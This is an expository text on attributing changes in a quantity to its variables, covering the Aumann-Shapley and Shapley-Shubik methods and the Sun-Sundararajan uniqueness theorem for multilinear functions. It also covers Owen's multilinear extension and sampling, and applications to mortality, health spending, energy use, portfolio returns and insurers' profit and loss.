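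When attributing a change, demand monotonicity requires that a larger rise in one variable, with everything else the same, should not reduce the credit given to that variable. Violating this requirement is harder to condemn in an explanation than in a bill. In *xy*/(*x* + *y*), a large *x* makes *y* the bottleneck, and one could reasonably give *y* more of the credit. The violation becomes a practical problem when a manager's bonus depends on the credit given to a variable, because the manager may then earn more by improving it less. This does not happen with multilinear functions such as the firm's spending.

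Redekop's reply also applies less widely in attribution, where variables can fall. Suppose *y* rises from 0 to 1 while *x* falls from 1, and the function is *x*²*y*, so the marginal effect of *x* grows with *x*. The Aumann-Shapley method attributes −0.375 to *x* if it falls to 0.25, but only −0.333 if it falls to 0, so the larger fall is attributed a smaller decrease. The same happens with (*x* + *y*)⁴, which is convex in both variables together. With the same rise in *y*, a fall in *x* from 1 to 0.2 is attributed −4.29, and a fall to 0 is attributed −4. This problem cannot arise in cost sharing, because every demand starts at zero and can only rise.

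Ordinal invariance matters whenever analysts transform their data, often by taking logarithms. Suppose revenue is price times quantity and both rise from 1 to 4, so revenue rises by 15. The Aumann-Shapley method attributes 7.5 to each. If the analyst takes the logarithm of price but not of quantity, the method attributes 8.51 to price and 6.49 to quantity. Taking logarithms of both restores the equal split, and the Shapley-Shubik method attributes 7.5 to each on any of these scales. Anyone who uses the Aumann-Shapley method on transformed data therefore needs a reason for the chosen scale, such as evidence that the variable moved evenly on that scale.

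## One method for multilinear functions, 2011

Cost-sharing theorists want a rule that works well for every possible cost function. A firm that wants to explain its own spending already knows that spending is amount times price times exchange rate, so it has little reason to care how a rule treats other functions. In 2011 Sun and Sundararajan therefore looked for axioms that determine the attributions within a small class of functions. They found five axioms that together allow only one method for sums of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods both reduce to that method on this class.

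### Starting from somewhere other than zero

The quickest way to turn a cost-sharing rule into an attribution method is to subtract the old cost shares from the new ones. This can give credit to a variable that has not changed, as in the *xy* example. The result is also absurd in the purchasing example, where all three variables changed. When a product's factors all start from zero, both rules divide the product equally among them, so each variable gets a third of 90 minus a third of 4, or 28.67. The price and the amount therefore get equal credit, although the price rose twelvefold and the amount rose by only a quarter.

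Subtraction also requires every variable to have a meaningful zero. Temperature, for example, has different zeros in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Sun and Sundararajan add that some dimensionless quantities in physics, such as the Reynolds number, have no natural reference point.

Sun and Sundararajan therefore defined an attribution method directly for every pair of points *r* and *s*, with completeness as part of the definition. In this setting, variables can fall as well as rise and attributions can be negative, whereas the uniqueness theorems of cost sharing assume that costs never fall as demand rises and that shares are never negative. They suspected that these theorems would hold for attribution after some modification, but did not rely on them. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) identifies several later uniqueness claims that fail because cost-sharing theorems were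 applied without checking these assumptions.

The five axioms refer to the box that has *r* and *s* at opposite corners:

- Dummy: if the function does not depend on a variable anywhere in the box, that variable receives zero. This covers every variable that has not changed.
- Additivity: the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the attributions for each.
- Conditional nonnegativity: if raising a variable never lowers the function in the box, a rise in that variable never receives a negative attribution, and a fall never receives a positive one.
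- Affine scale invariance: the attributions stay the same if an analyst multiplies a variable by a non-zero constant or adds a constant to it, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- Anonymity: the attributions do not depend on the variables' names or the order in which the analyst lists them.

The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods satisfy all five for every smooth function. The theorem is that on the smaller class nothing else does.

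### One free weight for *xy*

A multilinear function of two variables has the form *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dxy*. The constant never changes. The dummy axiom and completeness assign the change in *bx* to *x* and the change in *cy* to *y*. By additivity, the only remaining problem is how to divide the change in *xy*. (Additivity by itself covers only fractional multiples of *xy*. Conditional nonnegativity extends the result to every multiple *d*, because it stops the attribution from jumping about as *d* varies.)

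Let *x* go from *r*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>1</sub> and *y* from *r*<sub>2</sub> to *s*<sub>2</sub>. If *x* switches first, it receives (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)*r*<sub>2</sub>, and if it switches second, it receives (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)*s*<sub>2</sub>. A rule that gives weight *w* to the order in which *x* goes first attributes

$$z_x=(s_1-r_1)\bigl[w\,r_2+(1-w)\,s_2\bigr]$$

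to *x* and the rest to *y*. When both variables change, any number at all has this form for some *w*, so the formula is not yet a restriction. Conditional nonnegativity makes it one.

Suppose both variables rise. The function *x*(*y* − *r*<sub>2</sub>) never decreases as *x* rises within the box, because *y* is at least *r*<sub>2</sub>. Its attribution to *x* is (1 − *w*)(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>), which would be negative if *w* exceeded 1, so *w* cannot exceed 1. The function *x*(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *y*) rules out a negative *w* in the same way. So *w* lies between 0 and 1, and the rule is a weighted average of the two orders.

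Sun and Sundararajan prove the same for any number of variables, partly by counting. With three variables, the axioms other than conditional nonnegativity leave five numbers free: one for each of the products *xy*, *xz* and *yz*, and two for *xyz*, whose change has three shares with a known total. Six orders with weights that add up to 1 also leave five numbers free. With *k* variables, the count is

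$$k\,2^{k-1}-2^k+1 ,$$

which is 17 for four variables. The 24 orders of four variables have 23 free weights, so different weightings can lead to the same attributions. What matters is the total weight on each step, meaning the weight of all the orders in which variable *i* switches immediately after a particular set *S* of the others. Sun and Sundararajan show that these step weights match the possible attributions one to one, as long as the weights may be negative.

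To exclude negative weights, they construct a function for each step. The function is multilinear, never falls as variable *i* rises, and at the corners of the box responds to variable *i* only when exactly the variables in *S* have already switched. Variable *i* therefore gets credit only in orders that contain that step, and its attribution is the step's weight times the change in the function at that step. A negative weight would give a rising variable a negative attribution, contrary to the axiom.

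Every path method therefore gives the same result on multilinear functions as some weighted average of walks. For the function *xy*, the path *y* = *x*² from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes ⅓ to *x*. Averaging the two walks, with weight ⅔ on the one that changes *x* first and ⅓ on the one that changes *y* first, gives the same answer and needs only the function's values at the corners.

### From one weight to equal weights

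At this stage *w* could still vary from one pair of points to another. For example, a rule might switch *x* first whenever *x* starts above 10, and *y* first otherwise.

Affine scale invariance removes this freedom. Subtracting the old price of 1 from every price and dividing by the change of 11 converts the old price to 0 and the new price to 1. The same conversion works for every variable that changed. If a variable fell, the conversion multiplies it by a negative number, much as an airline might count empty seats instead of occupied ones. The function is still multilinear on the new scales, and the axiom leaves its attributions unchanged. Every change in two variables is equivalent to a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a single *w* applies to all of them.

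Anonymity then makes *w* equal to ½. Swapping *x* and *y* leaves the product *xy* and the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) unchanged, so the two attributions must be equal. With more variables, all orders must have equal weight, which is the Shapley-Shubik method. The Aumann-Shapley method satisfies the same axioms, so it must give the same attributions. Adding an additively separable part doesn't change this result, because additivity, dummy and completeness determine how that part is divided.

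If each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a multilinear function is a constant plus a sum of products such as *c*·*uvw*. As the variables go from 0 to 1, each product goes from 0 to its coefficient *c*, which is the joint effect of the variables in the product, or a variable's separate effect if there is only one. The variables in a product are interchangeable, so by anonymity the Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method divides their joint effect equally among them. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors*, trace this way of writing the Shapley value to John Harsanyi's work of 1963.

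### The purchasing example solved

For *xy* the method gives

$$z_x=(s_1-r_1)\,\frac{r_2+s_2}{2},\qquad z_y=(s_2-r_2)\,\frac{r_1+s_1}{2}.$$

Each variable's change is multiplied by the average of the other variable's old and new values. For *xyz*, the attribution to *x* is

$$z_x=(s_1-r_1)\,\frac{2r_2r_3+r_2s_3+s_2r_3+2s_2s_3}{6},$$

and the formulas for *y* and *z* follow by exchanging the variables. The factor 2 appears because *x* switches first in two of the six orders and last in two others. In each of the remaining two orders it switches between *y* and *z*.

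The amount rose by 1, while the price went from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. The amount therefore receives (2 + 1.5 + 12 + 36)/6 = 8.58. The price receives 11 × 34/6 = 62.33 and the exchange rate 0.5 × 181/6 = 15.08, and the exact figures add up to 86. The equal division of joint effects gives the same numbers:

| Effect | Size | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
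| Amount alone | 1 | 1 | | |
| Price alone | 44 | | 44 | |
| Exchange rate alone | 2 | | | 2 |
| Amount and price | 11 | 5.50 | 5.50 | |
| Amount and exchange rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | | 0.25 |
| Price and exchange rate | 22 | | 11 | 11 |
| All three | 5.5 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Total | 86 | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

Most of the 15.08 attributed to the exchange rate is its half of the 22 split between it and the price. A manager who regards the change in the exchange rate as bad luck can subtract the 15.08 before judging the two departments.

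A direct calculation along the straight line confirms that the two methods agree. At time *t* the price is (1 − *t*)·1 + *t*·12 and the exchange rate is (1 − *t*)·1 + *t*·1.5. The derivative of spending with respect to the amount is their product,

$$(1-t)^2\cdot 1+t(1-t)\,(1.5+12)+t^2\cdot 18 .$$

Averaged over *t* from 0 to 1, the factors (1 − *t*)², *t*(1 − *t*) and *t*² are ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓, the same weights as in the formula for *xyz*. For a product of *n* variables, the corresponding identity is

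$$\int_0^1 t^k(1-t)^{n-1-k}\,dt=\frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!} .$$

The left side is the weight that the straight line gives to a particular set of *k* new values, and the right side is the proportion of orders in which exactly those *k* variables switch before the one in question.

### Where the agreement ends

Sun and Sundararajan also proved the converse, that if the two methods agree for every start and end point, the function must belong to this class. With two variables, the proof consists of comparing areas.

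When both variables rise, *r* and *s* are the lower-left and upper-right corners of a rectangle. The mixed second derivative, ∂<sub>*xy*</sub>*f*, is the rate at which the effect of *y* grows as *x* grows. Its integral over the rectangle is the joint effect of the two changes. The straight line from *r* to *s* cuts the rectangle into an upper and a lower triangle.

At height *y*, let the line be at horizontal position *x*(*y*). The derivative with respect to *y* on the line exceeds the derivative on the left edge by the integral of ∂<sub>*xy*</sub>*f* between the two points. Adding this up over all heights gives

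$$z_y^{AS}=\bigl[f(r_1,s_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\bigr]+\iint_{\text{upper}}\partial_{xy}f\,dx\,dy .$$

The bracket is the effect of changing *y* alone, so the Aumann-Shapley method assigns the part of the joint effect in the upper triangle to *y* and the part in the lower triangle to *x*. The Shapley-Shubik method assigns half of the joint effect to each variable, so the methods agree exactly when the mixed derivative has the same integral over both triangles. For *x*²*y* on the unit square, the mixed derivative is 2*x*, which is larger towards the right. Its integral is ⅓ over the upper triangle and ⅔ over the lower one, matching the Aumann-Shapley attributions to *y* and *x* found earlier.

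Now suppose that the triangles balance in every rectangle. Cut one rectangle into four equal quarters. The diagonal runs through the lower-left and upper-right quarters, and the triangles balance within each of them. For the whole to balance, the upper-left and lower-right quarters must have equal integrals. So moving a rectangle right by its width and down by its height does not change the integral of ∂<sub>*xy*</sub>*f* over it.

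Suppose *Q* is a point below and to the right of *P*. If we divide the segment from *P* to *Q* into many equal steps and move a rectangle the size of one step from *P* to *Q*, the average of ∂<sub>*xy*</sub>*f* over the rectangle is the same at the end as at the beginning. As the steps get shorter, the rectangle shrinks to a point, so if ∂<sub>*xy*</sub>*f* is continuous, it has the same value at *P* as at *Q*. Any two points in the plane have a third point below and to the right of both, so the mixed derivative is the same everywhere. If its value is *c*, then *f* is *cxy* plus a function of *x* plus a function of *y*.

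With more variables, the argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed. The mixed derivative for variables *i* and *j* may depend on a third variable, as it does in *xyz*, but not on *i* or *j*. The general condition is

$$\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j}=0\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j ,$$

and Sun and Sundararajan show that exactly the sums of multilinear and additively separable functions satisfy it. This makes membership easy to check. The function *x*² + *xy* passes. The quotient *x*/*y* fails, so ratios such as cost per customer are outside the class.

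The converse holds only if the start point can vary. For *x*²*y*², both methods give equal shares whenever the variables start from zero, as they do in cost sharing. But if *x* goes from 0 to 1 while *y* goes from 1 to 2, the Aumann-Shapley method attributes 2.83 of the total change of 4 to *x*, and the Shapley-Shubik method attributes 2.5.

For any function outside the class, the two methods therefore give different attributions for at least one change. Both satisfy the five axioms, as does any fixed weighted average of them, so the axioms no longer determine the attributions.

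### Owen's extension of a game

The agreement of the two rules on multilinear functions has a forerunner in game theory. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, started from a finite cooperative game, which has a worth *v*(*S*) for each coalition but nothing in between. He extended it to a function on the whole cube from 0 to 1 in each coordinate:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{j\notin S}(1-x_j).$$

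If each player *i* joins a coalition independently with probability *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, then *f* is the coalition's expected worth. At a corner of the cube, every probability is 0 or 1, so *f* equals the worth of the coalition made up of the players with probability 1. No other multilinear function matches the game at all the corners.

Owen showed that a player's Shapley value is the integral of the partial derivative of *f* along the main diagonal. In later terms, the Aumann-Shapley method applied to his extension gives the Shapley value of the original game. For the lecture tour, where the fares are 120 for New York, 180 for Boston and 180 for both, the extension is 120*x* + 180*y* − 120*xy*. Along the diagonal, the derivatives are 120 − 120*t* and 180 − 120*t*. Their averages are 60 and 120, the same payments that Shapley's formula gave.

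Owen built a multilinear function from the values at the corners. Sun and Sundararajan started with a function that was already multilinear, so it is the extension of its own corner values, up to a change of scale. They also proved that the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods agree for every pair of points only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one.

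Owen's integral can also be used to estimate Shapley values when there are too many coalitions to evaluate. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, proposed a method now known as Owen sampling. It takes evenly spaced probabilities *q* from 0 to 1, draws random coalitions at each *q*, and averages the amounts a player adds to them.

Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, proved that this estimate is biased. In their example, any two of three players can obtain 1 together and a single player obtains nothing, so each player's Shapley value is ⅓. A player adds 1 only when exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This probability is 0, ½ and 0 at *q* = 0, ½ and 1, so the expected estimate is their average, ⅙. Drawing more coalitions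 at the same three values of *q* does not reduce the bias, which comes from giving the two ends of the interval too much weight. The expected estimate rises to 0.30 with 11 evenly spaced values and to 0.33 with 101.

Drawing *q* at random removes the bias, but Pollmann and Staudacher proved that this is the same as drawing coalitions directly with the weights in Shapley's formula, so the extension adds nothing. Random *q* was also less accurate than the biased method in all five of their tests, which used an airport-cost game with 100 players, a voting game with 50 and three models trained on real data. This is probably because the biased method's evenly spaced values of *q* reduce random variation. Drawing one random *q* from each of many equal intervals was unbiased and about as accurate as the biased method. The most accurate method drew the same number of coalitions of each size, without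 using *q*, although it needed about 70,000 evaluations to work reliably for the airport game.

### Computing the attributions

Sampling is unnecessary if the function is a known sum of products. The Shapley-Shubik formula for a product of *n* variables involves up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> corners, but Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm that avoids listing them.

To find the attribution to one variable, consider the other *n* − 1. The formula gives the same weight to all corners at which exactly *k* of them have switched, so only the sum over those corners matters. Call this sum *X*<sub>*k*</sub>. It is the sum, over all ways of choosing *k* variables, of the product of the chosen variables' new values and the remaining variables' old values. The algorithm brings in the variables one at a time. When it adds a variable with old value *r* and new value *s*, it updates the sums by

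$$X_k^{\text{new}}=s\,X_{k-1}+r\,X_k .$$

In each combination, *k* − 1 of the earlier variables have switched if the added variable has, and *k* have switched if it has not. In the purchasing example, the variables other than price are the amount, which goes from 4 to 5, and the exchange rate, which goes from 1 to 1.5.

| Variables included | *X*<sub>0</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub> | *X*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
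| None | 1 | | |
| Amount | 4 | 5 | |
| Amount and exchange rate | 4 | 11 | 7.5 |

The weights ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓ turn the last row into 5.67, and multiplying by the price change of 11 gives 62.33.

The number of steps for one variable grows as *n*², and the computer needs to keep only the latest row. With 30 variables, the table has fewer than 500 entries, while the box has more than a billion corners. For a function with *N* product terms, the algorithm runs once per term, so each variable takes about *n*²*N* steps. The saving depends on *N* being small, but a multilinear function can have as many as 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms, and the extension of an arbitrary game usually has about that many.

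In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) compute the integral along the line instead. For a product of *n* variables, each partial derivative along the line is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *n* − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, integrates it exactly from its values at about *n*/2 well-chosen points. For *xy*, the derivatives at the midpoint are enough to give the exact attributions. The firm's spending needs two points, at about 21% and 79% of the way from *r* to *s*. Price times exchange rate is 3.68 at the first and 13.49 at the second, and their average is the amount's 8.58.

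At each point, the derivatives for different variables are nearly the same product, each with one factor missing. Mohammadi and colleagues reuse that product to compute all *n* attributions in about *n*² steps, compared with about *n*³ when the 2011 algorithm is run separately for each variable. For a survival model with 396,065 variables, the exact calculation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced the time to 0.36 seconds.

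Wei and Wei point out that this count of steps omits the work of finding the points and weights, most of which are irrational numbers that a computer has to round. For products whose factors lie between 0 and 1, they compute one player's value exactly and derive approximations to the others from it, with guaranteed error bounds. In a network of 100 devices, this took about 18,000 operations, with errors below 0.0000004. Averaging over 100,000 random orders took 40 million operations, with an error of about 0.0008.

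### Objections that no longer apply

Several objections to one rule or the other concern functions that are not multilinear. Demand monotonicity, which the Aumann-Shapley method violates for *xy*/(*x* + *y*), holds for every multilinear function because the attribution to a variable is its change times an average slope that depends only on the other variables. In the purchasing example, each unit of price increase receives 5.67 whether the price rises by 11 or by 20. The size of a fall doesn't affect the attribution per unit either. For *x*²*y* with *y* rising, a larger fall in *x* could give *x* a smaller negative attribution, but this cannot happen with the firm's spending.

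The objection that the Shapley-Shubik method depends on how an accountant groups sales also no longer applies when the groups enter as a sum. If revenue is price times total sales, and total sales are split into northern and southern sales, revenue is still multilinear. The method then attributes to the two regions together the same amount it attributed to total sales before the split. Sun and Sundararajan could therefore omit the average cost axiom.

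They note that the common method inherits ordinal invariance from the Shapley-Shubik method, whose attributions are the same on any scale. But a change of scale can make a multilinear function no longer multilinear. Suppose the firm quotes its exchange rate the other way round, as foreign currency per unit of home currency. The rate then falls from 1 to ⅔, and spending is amount times price divided by the rate. The Shapley-Shubik attributions are still 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08, but the Aumann-Shapley method now gives 8.36, 60.66 and 16.98. In practice, it makes sense to look for a scale on which the function is multilinear and, if there is one, to use it for both methods.

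That advice can favor one answer over another. For the copper cable, it means recording the area, which gives thickness a share of ½, but an engineer with reason to think the diameter grew evenly could still defend a share of ⅔. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either scale.

### What the axioms take for granted

Sun and Sundararajan's uniqueness theorem has an advantage over many others because it assumes no path and derives the weighted orders in the proof. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that theorems used to justify a straight-line method for neural networks fix the class of methods and the path in advance. But Sun and Sundararajan's theorem is only as convincing as its axioms, and a firm can have good reasons to reject some of them.

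Anonymity is the easiest axiom to dispute, because there is sometimes a reason to treat variables differently. Sun and Sundararajan impose it because they see no such reason in advance. But if the exchange rate moved on the first day of the quarter and the departments made their decisions afterwards, the firm could switch the rate first and average over the order of the other two variables. It would then attribute 2 to the rate, 9.75 to the amount and 74.25 to the price. This rule satisfies the other four axioms.

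Additivity excludes a common rule of thumb, which scales up the effect each variable would have had alone. In the example those effects are 1, 44 and 2, and scaling them to a total of 86 gives 1.83, 80.51 and 3.66. The rule satisfies anonymity and affine scale invariance. But a firm with two suppliers would get different answers depending on whether it applied the rule to each supplier or to the total. The rule also gives no answer for *xy* starting from zero, because neither variable has any effect alone.

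Even for someone who accepts all five axioms, the attributions may not measure responsibility. The method attributes 8.58 to the manufacturing department's decision to buy one more unit. If the price had stayed at 1, it would have attributed 1.25 to the same decision. Most of the 8.58 is the department's share of joint effects that involve a price the procurement department negotiated.

The axioms also take the list of variables as given. Suppose the firm records the price directly in home currency, so that it rises from 1 to 18 and the exchange rate is no longer a separate variable. The method now attributes 9.50 to the amount instead of 8.58, although the purchases and payments are the same. The joint effect of all three variables, 5.5, is now a joint effect of two, so the method assigns half of it to the amount instead of a third. Both calculations apply the method correctly, and choosing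 between them means deciding whether price and exchange rate are one cause or two.

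## Explaining changes in spending, mortality, energy use and profits

Demographers, energy analysts, fund managers and insurers have to explain why a figure changed, and they developed many of their formulas within their own fields. Several of these formulas are the Shapley-Shubik or Aumann-Shapley method under another name. Others follow a different path from the old values to the new ones and give different answers even when the function is a simple product of its variables.

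### Population, age structure and rates

A country's crude death rate, its deaths divided by its population, depends on the death rate at each age and the share of the population at each age. *Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* credits Evelyn Kitagawa with the first formula for splitting the difference between two crude death rates into a part due to each. Her 1955 formula is the 2011 formula for *xy*, applied to each age group and added up.

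Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, covered products of many factors and other functions as well. Medical researchers now often use the version with three factors to explain changes in the number of people with a disease. If *P* is the total population, *A*<sub>*a*</sub> the proportion of people in age group *a* and *R*<sub>*a*</sub> the rate of disease in that group, the number of cases is

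$$N=\sum_a P\,A_a\,R_a .$$

The formula averages the effect of changing each factor over all six orders, so it is the Shapley-Shubik method. *Trends and projections of IHD burden attributable to dietary high sodium* writes out this formula with the same weights of ⅓ and ⅙ as the formula for *xyz*. *Changing Epidemiology of Refractive Disorders in the Western Pacific Region, 1990–2023* uses the same kind of average and calls it a Shapley decomposition. The number of cases is multilinear, so the Aumann-Shapley method would give the same result. The result is also the same whether the age groups' proportions change together or separately, because no product contains two of them.

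Jin, Jin and Cui (2026), in *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023*, applied the formula to 54 countries. Estimated new cases in Africa rose from 16,357 to 31,503 a year, and deaths from 9,261 to 16,467. Population growth accounted for 39.8% to 58.8% of the increase, depending on whether the measure was new cases, existing cases, deaths or years of healthy life lost. Changes in age structure and in the rates at each age accounted for the rest. Jin and colleagues do not treat the change in rates as a causal effect, because part of it may reflect better detection.

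*Trends in the burden of sickle cell disorders in Sierra Leone, 1990–2023* uses a two-stage variant. It first divides the change in deaths between population size and the crude death rate, and then divides the part due to the crude death rate between age structure and the death rates at each age. Population size therefore receives half of any joint effect of all three factors, and the other two receive a quarter each. Das Gupta's formula would give each factor a third.

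Some analysts weight each change by a single period's value instead of an average of the two periods. *Competing Demographic Drivers of Hospital Expenditures* multiplies the change in population by one period's spending per person, and the change in spending per person by the other period's population. The two parts add up to the total change in spending, but one of them includes the entire joint effect of the two changes.

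The start and end points can also be two places. *Drivers of Variation in Health Care Spending Across US Counties* (Dieleman, Weil and colleagues, 2025) used Das Gupta's method to explain why each state's spending per person differed from the national average. The four factors were the population's age and sex, disease prevalence, the use of services per case, and the price and intensity of each service. Utah spent the least per person, mainly because its population was young. New York spent the most, and high price and intensity explained a substantial part of the difference.

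Dieleman and colleagues also used the Shapley value to divide the variation in spending across 3,110 counties. Use of services explained 64.8% of the variation, and price and intensity explained 24.1%. They cite earlier research in which price and intensity accounted for 50% of the growth in national spending between 1996 and 2013. Both findings can be true because a factor that rises everywhere can explain much of the growth over time but little of the difference between counties.

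### Life expectancy

Life expectancy depends on death rates through an exponential function, because people have to survive every earlier age to reach a later one, so it is not a sum of products of the kind in Das Gupta's basic formula. *Disparities in length of life across developed countries* reports that in the 1980s Andreev, Arriaga and Pressat independently found formulas for dividing a change in life expectancy by age.

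Shiro Horiuchi, John Wilmoth and Scott Pletcher published a more general method in 2008, a path method that assumes the variables change gradually. When data exist for only two dates, the analyst has to assume a path between them. *Contributions of injury deaths to changes in life expectancy and disparity*, a comparison of the G7 countries, assumes that all the variables change in proportion. They therefore move along a straight line from their values at the first date to their values at the second, which makes the method the Aumann-Shapley method.

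Sauerberg (2026), in *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change*, uses a different path. Within each year, every death rate changes at a constant percentage rate, so its logarithm moves in a straight line. The change in life expectancy over the year is then

$$\Delta e_0=-\sum_x \bar w_x\,\rho_x ,$$

where ρ<sub>*x*</sub> is the change in the logarithm of the death rate at age *x*. The weight *w*<sub>*x*</sub> is the proportion of people who die at that age times the years they could otherwise have expected to live, and the bar denotes its average over the year.

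The weights shrink as mortality falls. If death rates between ages 50 and 80 fell by 5% every year from Germany's 2019 level, life expectancy would rise by 0.28 years in the first year but by 0.08 years in the thirtieth. The same percentage fall in death rates can therefore raise life expectancy by different amounts in two populations.

Between 1990 and 2019, life expectancy rose by 8.59 years for East German men and by 6.36 years for West German men. To explain the 2.23-year difference, Sauerberg writes each age's contribution as a weight times a change in mortality, and splits the difference with Kitagawa's formula. Faster falls in death rates account for 1.70 years, and the higher weights in the East account for 0.53. In Spain, men gained 1.68 years more than women over the same period, but the weights account for all of this difference.

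### Constant growth rates and energy use

Energy analysts often use the same constant-growth path in a formula called the logarithmic mean Divisia index. Suppose a country's output rises from 1 to 4 and its energy use per unit of output rises from 1 to 2. Total energy use is the product *xy*, which rises from 1 to 8. The index attributes to output

$$z_x=L\,\ln\frac{s_1}{r_1},\qquad L=\frac{f(s)-f(r)}{\ln f(s)-\ln f(r)} .$$

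The number *L* is the logarithmic mean of the old and new totals, here 7/ln 8 ≈ 3.37. Output receives 3.37 × ln 4 ≈ 4.67, and energy per unit receives 3.37 × ln 2 ≈ 2.33. The Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method gives 4.5 and 2.5.

The formula follows from letting both variables grow at constant rates. At time *t* output is 4<sup>*t*</sup>, energy per unit is 2<sup>*t*</sup> and total energy use is 8<sup>*t*</sup>. The credit to output is

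$$\int_0^1 y\,x'\,dt=\ln 4\int_0^1 8^t\,dt=\frac{7\ln 4}{\ln 8}=\frac{14}{3}.$$

At every moment, each variable's credit is its growth rate times current energy use. Output always grows twice as fast as energy per unit, so it accounts for two thirds of the increase of 7. Halfway along this path, output is 2 and energy per unit is 1.41, compared with 2.5 and 1.5 halfway along the straight line.

A product of more variables works in the same way. For the firm that buys a good abroad, the index attributes 6.16 to the amount, 68.64 to the price and 11.20 to the exchange rate, compared with 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08 under the Aumann-Shapley-Shubik method. The index attributes more to the price than that method does because the price grew fastest in percentage terms.

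The index violates only one of the five axioms in the 2011 theorem, affine scale invariance. In the energy example, it gives the same result as a weighted average of the two orders of switching, with weight 4/9 on the order in which output switches first. This weight changes with the start and end points, which the axiom does not allow.

If the variables grow at constant rates, the attribution therefore depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose that the energy used for cooling equals the number of cooled buildings times the number of degrees by which the outdoor temperature exceeds 20 °C. The number of buildings rises from 1 to 2 and the excess from 1 to 4 degrees, so energy use again rises from 1 to 8. If temperature is measured as the excess, it accounts for 4.67 of the increase. If it is measured as the thermometer reading, which rises from 21 to 24 °C, it accounts for 4.36, or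 4.35 if the reading is in Fahrenheit. The straight line gives 4.5 in all three cases.

A variable that starts at zero has no growth rate. Suppose the number of homes doubles from 1 to 2 while the proportion with electric heating goes from 0 to 1, and electricity use for heating equals their product. The straight line attributes 1.5 to the switch to electric heating and 0.5 to the extra homes. If the analyst replaces the zero with one millionth so that the index can be calculated, the index attributes about 0.10 to the extra homes, and this amount approaches zero as the replacement gets smaller.

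Sauerberg met this problem when comparing how life expectancy changed in different countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Sauerberg left out Estonia, Finland, Ireland and Latvia because each had at least one age group with no recorded deaths in one of the years, which made the change in the logarithm undefined.

Constant growth may describe changes in output and energy use better than the straight line does, because these quantities have natural zeros and often grow by a steady percentage. Affine scale invariance then matters less. The case for constant growth is weaker for temperatures, and the index cannot handle a variable that changes sign.

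### Portfolios and insurers' profits

An investment fund's return is the sum of each asset class's weight times its return. Performance attribution compares the fund with a benchmark portfolio, which serves as the starting point. If the benchmark has 40% in shares that return 5%, and the fund has 60% in shares that return 8%, shares contribute 2 percentage points to the benchmark's return and 4.8 to the fund's.

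The standard calculation attributes 1.0 point of the difference to allocation (holding more shares) and 1.2 points to selection (choosing better ones). It leaves the remaining 0.6 points as a separate term. Sun and Sundararajan say this term completes the total but offers no insight. Their method divides it equally, which gives 1.3 points to allocation and 1.5 to selection.

European insurers have a legal reason to explain their profits. Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, note that the EU's Solvency 2 rules require an insurer that uses its own risk model to attribute its profits and losses to the model's categories of risk. They compared three ways of doing this for a ten-year corporate bond in dollars held by a European investor between 2003 and 2022. Its value in euros is

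$$P=\frac{x}{(1+r+s)^{10}},$$

where *x* is the exchange rate, *r* the interest rate and *s* the credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand because the company might default.

Changing one variable at a time and resetting it before changing the next leaves the joint effects unexplained. The unexplained part averaged 0.4% of the bond's face value with annual or quarterly steps, and in 2020 it reached −2.4% with quarterly steps. Insurers can avoid this with a walk like the banks', which they call a "waterfall", but the result then depends on the order in which the variables are changed. In 2022 the part attributed to the exchange rate varied by 1.9 percentage points across the six possible orders. Flaig and Junike recommend averaging the results from all six, which is the Shapley-Shubik method.

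Using a single order can also hide a risk. A European investor owns one unit of an American share index worth 880 dollars, at 0.95 euros to the dollar, and has agreed to sell 880 dollars at that rate a year later. The index rises to 1,110 and the dollar falls to 0.79 euros, so the investor gains 181.70 euros. If the exchange rate switches first, its contribution is zero, because the contract protects all 880 dollars. An investor who saw only this calculation might conclude that the hedge was perfect. If the exchange rate switches second, its contribution is −36.80 euros, because the 230 dollars of growth were unprotected and each lost 0.16 euros. Averaging the two orders attributes −18.40 euros to the exchange rate and 200.10 to the index.

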